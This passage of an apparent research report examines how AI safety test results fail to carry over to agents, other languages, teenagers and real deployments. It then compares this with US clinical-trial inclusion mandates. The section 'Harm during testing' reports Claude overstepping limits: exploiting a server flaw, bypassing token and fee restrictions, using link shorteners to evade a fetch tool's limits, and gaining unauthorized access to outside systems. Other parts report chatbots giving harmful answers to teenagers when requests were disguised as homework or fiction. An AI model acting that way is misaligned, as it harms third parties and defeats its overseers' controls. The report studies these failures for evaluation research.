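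Other comparisons found similar results. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that one model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and they often carried out a harmful task when they had to infer the danger from several screens. Adding one sentence describing the danger to the user's instructions reduced the rate of harmful actions by 16 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model. The models could recognize the harm, but a test that states it openly would overestimate how often they recognize it when it isn't stated.

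*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested two models as agents in nine languages. The models passed about 46% and 23% of the tests on average. The best pass rates were about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The two exercises used different models and tasks, and the agents failed some tests through incompetence, so the size of the drop is unreliable. The agents' overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the two models did better in English.

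### What an average can't establish

Measured safety carries over best between familiar harms that a model should refuse in chat. It carries over only partly between languages, since results in nine languages help rank prompts in a tenth but don't reveal that language's particular weak points. Refusing harmful requests is poor evidence that a model is truthful or culturally sensitive, and refusing them in chat is poor evidence that it will behave safely as an agent. None of these experiments tested whether safety with adults carries over to teenagers.

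Even when two scores are strongly correlated, one predicts the other only roughly. If they are linearly related with correlation r, knowing one score reduces the spread of the other to √(1 − r²) times its full value. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.74, which gives 0.67, so models with the same rate of unsafe answers would still vary in cultural sensitivity about two-thirds as much as all models do.

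Even if models' safety scores in tested and untested settings are perfectly correlated, the models can still be unsafe in the untested setting. Suppose three models refuse 90%, 80% and 70% of harmful requests in chat, but only 30%, 20% and 10% as agents. The rank correlation is 1 because the models stay in the same order, yet even the best one carries out most harmful requests as an agent.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Two scaffolds changed average safety by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of this drop came from the test itself, because the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing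 the questions on.

The third scaffold's average effect was a poor predictor of its effect on individual models. On questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Their average change is a gain of one point, so a developer relying on it would wrongly conclude that the scaffold barely affects either model.

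## What deployed systems revealed about untested harms

Researchers choose which untested cases to try in their experiments, but users of a widely used product soon run into cases that no tester thought of. Some of the resulting failures turn up in lawsuits, news reports and companies' own logs, and outside groups find others by testing the finished product. In the best-documented failures, the developer had usually tested for something close to the harm, but not for the form that users encountered.

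### Suicidal users and emotional dependence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reports the suicide of a man who had talked for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, dies by suicide in Florida |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
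| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user of ChatGPT, dies by suicide in California |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and Raine's parents sue the company |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies and adds both subjects to its standard release testing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its first tests designed for users under 18 |

OpenAI began testing releases for emotional reliance 31 months after the Belgian report, a year after the suit against Character.AI and two months after the suit against OpenAI. Tests for teenagers followed ten months later.

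The Raine lawsuit may not have prompted the October tests, because OpenAI had written in GPT-5's system card, weeks before the parents sued, that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. It may also have run private tests earlier. But researchers could study the problem to some extent by March 2025, since the MIT work included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. A lack of methods therefore explains only part of the delay, and weak commercial incentives may explain some of the rest.

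OpenAI was already testing for suicide and self-harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced the new tests, describes the company's metrics for these harms as "longstanding". But its safeguards were weaker in some settings. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, lists long conversations among the situations where safeguards needed strengthening. People who become attached to a chatbot tend to have long conversations with it.

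In the same August statement, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and that poor responses in mental health emergencies were over 25% less common than with GPT-4o, an earlier model. In October it ran its new tests on both the August version of GPT-5 and an updated one. The table gives the share of answers that broke none of OpenAI's rules.

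| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August model did far worse on the two new subjects than on the two that already had tests. The August claim could still be true, because a model can give a quarter fewer bad answers than its predecessor and still give many. But a reader could easily have taken that comparison as reassurance.

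Some of that difference arises because OpenAI deliberately used hard prompts that its existing models had handled badly. Those models were bound to score low, and almost any new model would have scored somewhat higher. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the October model and to grade it. In a more independent check, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. This improvement is real, but much less dramatic than a rise from 27.3% to 92.6%.

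One company's new tests don't protect users of another company's product. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that three companion apps, Chai (the app in the Belgian case), Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to crisis support when their messages contained signs of self-harm.

### Tests from children's accounts

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested two AI features in Google Search. AI Overview writes a summary above ordinary search results, and AI Mode works like a chatbot. The nonprofit's report, *Google Search* (2026), covers more than 2,600 interactions from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, on subjects ranging from homework to deepfakes. For each feature, the testers identified 214 mental health prompts that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overview gave one in 58% of these cases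 and AI Mode in 77%, both below the 95% the testers required.

Google's AI Overview recognized 71% of explicit statements about suicide but only about half of indirect ones, such as "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore". Google's AI Mode gave a referral in 96% of suicide cases, so the company evidently had the technology to do better.

Google's earlier promises were general. Its search guidelines hold health and safety topics to a higher standard, but Common Sense Media found that neither Google's family safety guidance nor its search content policies mentioned the two AI features. After the test, Google called many of the prompts "ambiguous and contrived", according to Android Authority's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026). Education Week (2026) reports that Google could not replicate many of the results and got better answers in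 its own testing.

Google had seen a draft before publication and said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, which could explain part of the failure to replicate. The complaint about ambiguity is weaker against a test of crisis detection than against a test of everyday searches, because many people in distress don't say so plainly. Benchmark designers often discard such borderline items. A more serious limitation is that every account was in the San Francisco Bay Area, since Google adapts its answers to the user's location.

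OpenAI's own August 2026 results for teenagers using ChatGPT were nearly perfect on self-harm but weaker on eating disorders. They can be compared with *Safety Not Found*, an outside test published that November by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the group set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, and used 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 41% of the answers harmful.

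The testers then retried the prompts that had produced safe answers, disguising them as homework or fiction, and the harmful share of all 120 prompts rose to 82%. Some headlines gave only the 82% figure, which includes prompts that had produced harmful answers without a disguise. About 71 prompts got a safe answer at first, and roughly 49 of those (69%) later got a harmful one. These percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary teenager will see harmful advice, because the testers chose the prompts and kept trying after a refusal.

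The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both show a particular weakness on eating disorders, where the group judged half the answers harmful. The group also counted an answer as harmful if it gave enabling information with a warning. In one case, ChatGPT said it could not create menus for very low calorie limits, then gave hypothetical examples, including one for a day with no calories. A test that gave credit for the warning would have scored this answer differently.

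The disguised requests involved a type of harm for which OpenAI had reported no jailbreak results a year earlier. Its October 2025 document gave such results for crime, violence, hate and sexual content, but not for self-harm or eating disorders.

The group also tested OpenAI's parental alerts, which no score for a model's answers can measure. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, so the testers linked each account to a parent's account in the same country. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. No alert concerned eating disorders or drugs.

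OpenAI may have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. It estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would produce 450 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones per million messages. The risk of so many false alarms is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why similar conversations led to alerts in Ireland and not in the US.

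Advocacy groups have aims of their own. Oregon sued OpenAI the week before *Safety Not Found* came out, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays a statement from the group behind the report that its earlier research was helping the state's case. That research also tested ChatGPT, and the Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* reports that more than half of the 1,200 prompts drew harmful responses. The drop to 41% in *Safety Not Found* isn't good evidence of progress unless both studies used the same prompts and scoring.

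Findings are more persuasive when groups using different prompts reach similar results. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of OpenAI's product for teenagers in October. Differences between products in one test are also useful, since every product faces the same prompts. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test of ten chatbots, conducted with CNN, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight chatbots were willing to help, but Claude reliably discouraged the plans, so the others' failures were avoidable.

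### Wrong answers about voting

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the prompts came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

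Anthropic had tested Claude on elections beforehand. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that two models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In a separate test, Claude searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, and Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". The announcement does not report whether the answers were correct.

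This gap probably mattered. About 33 in 100 answers were wrong. If Claude still searched at least 92% of the time in October, at most 8 of those 33 came without a search, so at least 25 were wrong even though Claude had searched. This assumes that the outside test used similar models and settings, which is uncertain because part of the test went through the API.

OpenAI left a similar gap. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a test for political bias and a partnership with Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with election officials, but gives no accuracy results. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides and found significant errors despite both companies' partnerships. For a Missouri address, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that didn't exist.

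*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, covered the logistics test and a separate one by NPR, in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but within two or three prompts four gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates, usually after the reporters said they were in a hurry.

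Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the replies:

- OpenAI said that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.
- Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the API. The nonprofit answered that it had compared API and web responses and found them comparable.
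- Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.
- Meta pointed to its spending on safety and security, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

OpenAI's objection applies much better to NPR's persistent questioning than to the logistics test, whose prompts came from common searches. Anthropic also gave a figure for exposure, which companies rarely do. In one September week, about 0.01% of American Claude conversations included requests for voting recommendations. That figure gives context for NPR's candidate lists, but it doesn't cover questions about deadlines or polling places.

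A second outside test found a similar error rate, which suggests that the first result did not depend on one set of prompts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were outdated or inaccurate, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Its total for problem answers was higher, at 29%, because it also counted incomplete and unclear answers, which made up 16%.

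These problems were already documented in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that early that year, election officials and AI researchers judged about half the answers inaccurate in a test of several models, including Claude. Meta called the findings "meaningless", saying they did not reflect normal use, according to Fortune (2024). More than two years later, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's election announcement included an accuracy result. For emotional reliance, outside evidence was at least followed by a published release test.

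### Harm during testing

Some harms occur before release, while a developer is testing or using its own model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

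Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. These cases don't contradict its claim that the risk of *catastrophic* harm from misalignment is low, since that claim doesn't cover minor trespasses. But outsiders can't easily check how severe they were, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems.

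In four more serious cases, Claude gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. The mistaken safety claim was therefore about the test environment, and even perfect test questions would not have corrected it.

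Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set that the first scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which makes the same behavior look over 2,500 times rarer. The first rate is more useful for planning a hacking test, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything.

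### From incidents to rates

A chat log can prove that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it is harder to prove that the advice caused a death. Common Sense Media cites an American suicide rate of 14.1 per 100,000 people a year. Among 100 million users with that rate, about 14,100 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would probably have used it in their last weeks. Individual logs can still be strong evidence, especially if the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, but a count of users who died can't show whether the chatbot raises or lowers the risk.

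Figures on how many users are exposed to a harm help, but they are rarely enough. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. It also says that an update reduced poor responses in such conversations by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate. That reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many people with a poor response.

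Without exposure data, outsiders have to guess. Common Sense Media calculated that even a 95% detection rate would leave Google missing about 1,900 crisis signals a year. It applied the national suicide rate to 270 million users, which gives about 38,000 deaths, and took 5% of that. It wrote that only "a meaningful fraction" of these people need to have made a relevant search, but its arithmetic requires all of them to have made one. The figure would be 380 if a fifth of them did, and could be much higher than 1,900 if each made several searches.

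Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, which adds another distortion. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people in a country where journalists report one case in ten, and to 5,000 people in a country where they report one in 200. The database would contain 100 cases from the first country and 25 from the second, although five times as many people received the advice in the second.

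The type of harm also affects whether it gets reported. A grieving family may find a chat log and take it to a lawyer, whereas a voter who gets no answer has little to show a reporter. In the midterm study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Researchers found this difference by asking the same questions in both languages, and a collection of news stories would probably have missed it.

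Comparing an incident database with a list of benchmark categories can reveal harms that have happened but still have no test. A category with no recorded incidents may still need a test, because the people affected may speak a language few reporters work in, or may never learn that an AI system was involved.

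## What trial inclusion mandates achieved

Medicine had coverage gaps long before AI did. For decades, doctors gave women and children many drugs that had been tested mainly on men. The United States responded with inclusion mandates, rules requiring clinical trials to enroll or study specified groups. The oldest dates from 1993, so researchers have had time to measure its effects.

### From exclusion to inclusion

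In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, issued a guideline that kept women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials in order to protect unborn children. *Twenty years and still counting* (Mazure and Jones, 2015) quotes the FDA's later acknowledgment that the guideline "may have led to a more general lack of participation of women" in drug studies.

In 1989, researchers reported that taking aspirin every other day substantially reduced the risk of a first heart attack in men aged 50 and over. The trial had enrolled 22,071 men and no women, so doctors had to guess whether the result applied to women. Sixteen years later, a trial of nearly 40,000 women found that aspirin did not reduce coronary artery disease in those under 65, although older women benefited much as men over 50 had.

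The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, adopted a policy in 1986 to encourage researchers to include women. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined the policy in 1990 and found little progress. NIH had taken almost three years to publish guidelines, and neither its own staff nor outside researchers understood the policy well. *Half the Population but Are Women Half the Population in Clinical Trials?*, an article from the American Society for Cell Biology, adds that NIH had no way to measure the inclusion of women in its trials. NIH therefore couldn't tell whether researchers were following its policy.

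Congress turned encouragement into a legal requirement with the NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993. A month later the FDA dropped its 1977 exclusion, allowing companies to include women in trials but not requiring them to. The FDA said it saw no regulatory basis for a routine requirement. The 1993 mandate therefore applied to research that NIH conducts or supports, but not to trials that drug companies pay for themselves.

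In 1998 the FDA began requiring companies to present safety and effectiveness data separately by sex, age and race. The rule applied only to data they had already collected, and it didn't require them to analyze or discuss the differences. Even so, Mazure and Jones report that when GAO checked in 2001, about a third of new drug applications did not present the data by sex.

### How the 1993 mandate works

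The Act, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994), ties funding to inclusion. Since fiscal year 1995, the director of NIH may not approve a proposal for clinical research unless it specifies how the researchers will comply with the mandate. Expert reviewers must also consider compliance when they judge a proposal's scientific merit.

Researchers may leave out women or minority groups if including them would be inappropriate for the participants' health or for the purpose of the research. A trial of a prostate cancer drug doesn't need women, for example. The director of NIH can allow other exceptions. But researchers can't cite cost as a reason to exclude a group from a clinical trial. Almost anyone could use that excuse, because finding participants from a small group nearly always takes extra time and money.

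The current version of the policy, NIH's *Revision* (2025), took effect in August 2025. Its strictest rules apply to phase 3 trials, which usually enroll several hundred people or more and compare a new treatment with an existing one or a control. Before such a trial, researchers must review earlier evidence on whether the treatment works differently by sex, race or ethnicity, and their findings determine what they must do next.

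| Earlier evidence | What the trial must do |
|---|---|
| Strongly supports an important difference | Answer a separate main question for each group, with enough participants in each |
| Strongly supports no important difference | No requirement to select participants by sex, race or ethnicity, though NIH still strongly encourages including and analyzing these groups |
| Settles neither | Enroll enough women and minority participants for a "valid analysis" |

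An important difference here is one that matters for patients or public health, whether or not it is statistically significant. Statistical significance depends partly on the size of the trial, so a huge trial can detect a difference too small for any patient to notice, and a small trial can miss one that would change how doctors prescribe the drug.

The third case is the most useful precedent for AI. If nobody has studied whether a drug works differently in women, a researcher can't cite the lack of evidence as a reason to exclude them. AI developers often do something close to this when they describe a model as safe without having results for a language or age group. The second case prevents waste by letting researchers stop testing for a difference that good studies have already ruled out.

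A valid analysis is an unbiased comparison, one that would give the right answer on average if researchers repeated the trial many times. Researchers have to assign people from each group to treatment or control by a fair process such as randomization, judge the outcomes without bias and use sound statistics. The analysis doesn't need high statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference reliably.

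Suppose a trial of 1,000 people includes 60 Asian Americans, and the researchers randomly give half of them the new drug. With only 30 people in each half, one more recovery raises that half's recovery rate by more than three percentage points. The result for Asian Americans is valid but very imprecise. But if ten similar trials each published such a result, someone could combine the data on all 600 people. The policy allows small groups, which makes sense only if researchers publish the results for those groups.

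### Enrollment, analysis and publication

Two studies by Geller, Koch and colleagues checked how far researchers complied with the mandates. *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* (2011) examined federally funded trials published in nine medical journals in 2009. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (2018) examined NIH-funded trials published in 14 journals in 2015.

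| | Published in 2009 | Published in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 86 | 142 |
| Median share of women, in trials open to both sexes | 37% | 46% |
| Trials open to both sexes that reported results by sex | 25% | 26% |
| Trials that analyzed results by race or ethnicity | 36% | 13% |

By 2015, women made up nearly half of the participants in a typical trial open to both sexes, although 15% of these trials enrolled fewer than 30% women. But only about a quarter of the trials reported results by sex, even counting those that merely adjusted their overall result for sex. Such an adjustment doesn't show whether the treatment worked as well in women as in men.

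The fall in analysis by race, from 36% to 13%, is probably not real. A drop that large in samples of this size would be very unlikely by chance, yet Geller and colleagues found no statistically significant change since their earlier studies. They may have counted a broader range of analyses the first time. They also found no significant change in enrollment, so its rise from 37% to 46% is weak evidence of progress between 2009 and 2015.

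The mandate may still have raised enrollment before then. In 2000, GAO reported significant progress in including women in trials and credited the rule that reviewers must treat inclusion as part of a proposal's merit. But NIH had also opened an office for women's health research in 1990 and announced a set of very large studies of older women in 1991, so nobody can say how many women would have joined trials without the Act.

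GAO also found in 2000 that researchers weren't routinely designing trials to allow analysis by sex, and that those who did analyze results by sex didn't always publish them. Geller and colleagues found much the same 15 years later. A trial can enroll both sexes without analyzing their results separately or publishing that analysis.

The policy's wording helps explain why some analyses are missing. Researchers must include plans for separate analyses in their proposals and report their progress to NIH every year, but NIH only "strongly encourages" them to include the results in journal articles. Some of the missing analyses may therefore exist in reports to NIH that doctors never see. Others may never have been required, because the rules on valid analysis cover only phase 3 trials.

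Geller and colleagues recommend that journals set strong policies. For many phase 3 trials, the current NIH policy instead requires researchers to submit separate results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, generally within a year of collecting their main data. Trials published in 2015 can't show how well this requirement works, but it does at least cover results that a journal's editors would cut for lack of space.

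Researchers also rarely acknowledged that a lack of diversity among participants might limit how widely their results applied. They did so in only three of the 86 trials published in 2009. AI benchmark designers did somewhat better, since about a third of those in Yu and colleagues' review stated which risks they had left out.

Wider counts show that enrollment varies a good deal by group and by type of trial. *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials* (Buffenstein, Kaneakua and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,977 trials that began between 2008 and 2019, regardless of funder. Women made up an estimated 48.3% of participants, compared with 51.5% of American adults. Their share was 52.3% in phase 3 trials and 46.2% in the smaller phase 2 trials.

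Only 53% of these trials reported participants' race. Among those that did, Asian Americans made up an estimated 1.3% of participants but 5.0% of adults. Black Americans were overrepresented, at 17.0% of participants. No racial group's share changed significantly over the period.

The whole population is only a rough standard for trial enrollment, because diseases don't affect every group equally. If 70% of people with a disease are women, a trial that enrolls 50% women matches the census but underrepresents women with the disease. AI tests have the same problem when their mix of prompts doesn't match real use.

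NIH's rules seem to have worked well in one field, pediatric research. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* examined 363 NIH-funded trials and found that researchers usually reported race and ethnicity, and that minority groups were overrepresented compared with the US population. This is good evidence that a funder can get researchers to enroll a diverse group and describe it, but not that the researchers checked whether the treatments worked equally well in each group.

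Demographic reporting looks much worse in medical AI research. Of the 90 NIH-funded studies of AI for eye disease included in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, 48.9% reported participants' sex and 45.6% their race. The share reporting race rose from 11.1% in 2020 to 72.1% in 2021, then fell to 18.2% in 2022. NIH funding alone didn't ensure that studies reported even basic demographics. The figures may be low because many AI studies reuse existing images instead of recruiting patients, so the researchers may never have had the information.

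### Orders and rewards in children's medicines

The US both orders drug companies to run studies in children and rewards them for doing so. Before 1997, according to the FDA, more than 80% of approved drugs had no labeling specific to children. Doctors prescribed many of these drugs to children anyway, known as off-label use, and had to work out the dose themselves.

The FDA first tried to improve matters in 1994, when it required companies to search their existing data for evidence to support new labeling for children. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that this produced few well-designed studies. This isn't surprising, since companies that had never studied a drug in children had little relevant data.

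Congress then passed laws, in 1997 and 2002, that reward a company for completing the studies in children that the FDA requests. The company gets six more months of exclusive marketing rights, which delays competition from cheaper copies. In 1998 the FDA also issued a rule to require such studies. According to *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*, opponents successfully challenged the rule in court, so Congress gave the FDA the necessary power through the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003.

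*Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* (Pai and Nahata, 2026) gives figures for 768 products whose labels changed between 2002 and 2019 to include information about children. The mandate alone accounted for 63% of them (about 484), the incentive alone for 21% (about 161), and the two together for 16% (about 123).

These figures don't prove that mandates work three times as well as incentives, because the mandate covers many new drugs automatically, whereas the incentive depends on the FDA requesting a study and the company agreeing to it. *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* also points out that a company can earn the incentive for a study it had to do anyway, so some of the 16% may be studies that companies would have completed without the extra six months.

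Companies rarely turn down the reward. The FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress, states that companies accepted 92 of the 96 requests the agency issued between mid-2015 and mid-2020. But companies often propose the studies and negotiate the details before the FDA issues a request, and many proposals never lead to one. The FDA acknowledges that the high acceptance rate suggests it requests studies that companies are willing to do.

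The incentive also favors drugs that sell well. Six months of exclusivity protects about $500 million in sales for a drug that earns $1 billion a year, but only $5 million for one that earns $10 million, which may not cover the cost of a trial. Exclusivity is worth nothing for an old drug that already has cheap competitors. NIH runs a separate program for such drugs, which had produced new labeling for ten of them by 2020. An incentive for AI testing would probably also lead companies to favor tests for the harms and languages that matter to their best customers.

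The mandate can reach drugs for which the reward is too small, but the studies it requires are often late. The law expects companies to study children before a drug goes on sale, but the FDA can let them finish afterwards, and it often does. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed the requirements attached to new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies had completed 122 (55.0%) of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, but only 54 (24.3%) by the original deadline. The other 100 were past their original deadlines or had been dropped.

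Companies complete more of the studies over time, but many still run late. Ten years after approval, they should have completed 92.0% but had completed an estimated 59.5%. They had extended the timeline for more than half of the 222 studies, by an average of 2.9 years. The FDA grants about 70% of requests for extensions, and the public explanations are often as vague as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management".

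Some delay is unavoidable. Few children have any given disease, and researchers need consent from parents and often agreement from the children. Recruitment is harder once a drug is on the market, because families have less reason to join a trial and risk a placebo when a doctor can already prescribe the drug. As in AI testing, companies also tended to answer the easier questions first. McGonigle and colleagues found that companies completed 71.4% of studies of how the body handles a drug, but only 46.6% of studies of whether it works.

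Weak enforcement probably contributes too. The FDA can send a company a public letter for missing the final deadline, but not for missing earlier milestones. By law, the FDA also can't fine companies for missing these studies, although it can fine them over required studies in adults. Bills to remove this exemption failed in 2023 and 2024.

Unfavorable results took especially long to reach doctors. On average, the label changed 5.7 years after a drug's original approval when studies supported its first approval for children, but 8.3 years after when they showed a lack of safety or benefit in children. During the extra time, doctors could keep prescribing a drug that was unsafe or ineffective for children.

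The size of this gap is uncertain because only seven labels fell into the unfavorable group. The researchers' statistical test also compared three kinds of label change at once, including expansions of an approved age range, which took just 3.8 years. The public records don't give a reason for the delay. Companies have less commercial reason to hurry with bad news, but failed studies may also take longer because researchers try other doses first.

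A drug can count as tested in children without any data on babies. McGonigle and colleagues found that 79.3% of the required studies included adolescents, while only 18.3% included newborns in their first month. The FDA also says that the two laws have generally not led to significantly more research on diseases specific to newborns.

### The diversity action plan law

In December 2022 Congress extended planned inclusion to companies' own trials. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act requires a company running a late-stage drug trial to send the FDA a diversity action plan. The plan must set enrollment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, give reasons for them and explain how the company will meet them. The Act doesn't set quotas. The requirement was to apply to trials that began enrolling people more than 180 days after the FDA published final guidance.

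The FDA published draft guidance in 2024 and removed it from its website in January 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programs. *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order* (DiAngelo, 2025) reports that a doctors' group sued over the removal of health information from government websites, and that on February 11 a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore it. The draft was back online the next day.

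The ruling was a limited victory for the law. The judge found that the agencies had removed the pages without proper notice or procedure, but didn't order the FDA to finish the guidance. Restoring a draft also doesn't start the 180-day clock, so companies still didn't have to submit plans.

In December 2025 the FDA issued a final document on a related subject, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which is separate from the guidance on action plans. It replaces *Enhancing the Diversity of Clinical Trial Populations*, a set of nonbinding FDA recommendations that predates the 2022 law. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that the new version doesn't explicitly mention diversity.

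In some ways, the new document covers more people than the law does. Besides sex, race, ethnicity and age, it considers where participants live and whether they have disabilities, damaged organs, other illnesses or a very high or low body weight. These factors can greatly affect safety. For example, a drug that the kidneys clear may be safe for most people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. But the FDA only recommends that companies enroll such patients, whereas the 2022 law would have made them set goals for the groups it names.

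The FDA has continued to issue such advice. *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a revised draft that still tells companies to study sex differences and notes that women remain underrepresented in some areas of medicine. In July, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported three final documents meant to let more patients into cancer trials.

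The older NIH mandate kept its main requirements through the same change of government. NIH's July 2025 revision replaced "sex/gender" with "sex" and updated the racial and ethnic categories, but it kept the ban on using cost as an excuse, the three cases and the duty to plan a valid analysis. One likely reason is that Congress wrote the central duties into the 1993 Act and told NIH to publish guidelines within 180 days, whereas the duty in the 2022 law depended on a document that the FDA could leave unfinished.

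### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

An AI developer can stop at any of the three stages that Geller and colleagues measured. It can include Hindi prompts in a test but never calculate a separate score for Hindi, or calculate that score but publish only the average for all languages. A rule that required only the Hindi prompts would allow both, and Hindi speakers would still not know how the system performs in Hindi.

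Experience with children's medicines also suggests that a promise to test after release is much less useful than a test before it. This applies even more strongly to AI, because after a delay of 5.7 years most chatbots would no longer be in use when the results arrived.

Most of the practical excuses for leaving groups out of drug trials don't apply to AI evaluation. Testers don't need to recruit participants or get their consent to run a prompt, and software can translate it into another language. Comparisons are also easier, because a tester can give one model the same request in English and in Swahili, while a drug trial compares different men and women, who also differ in age, weight and health. The main difficulty is making sure the translation keeps the same meaning.

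Some AI tests do need people, such as trials of emotional reliance on a chatbot. A trial with 13-year-olds would also need their parents' permission. Developers of such tests face many of the same obstacles as drug companies. But these obstacles don't excuse a developer that hasn't run cheap written tests in a language it advertises support for.

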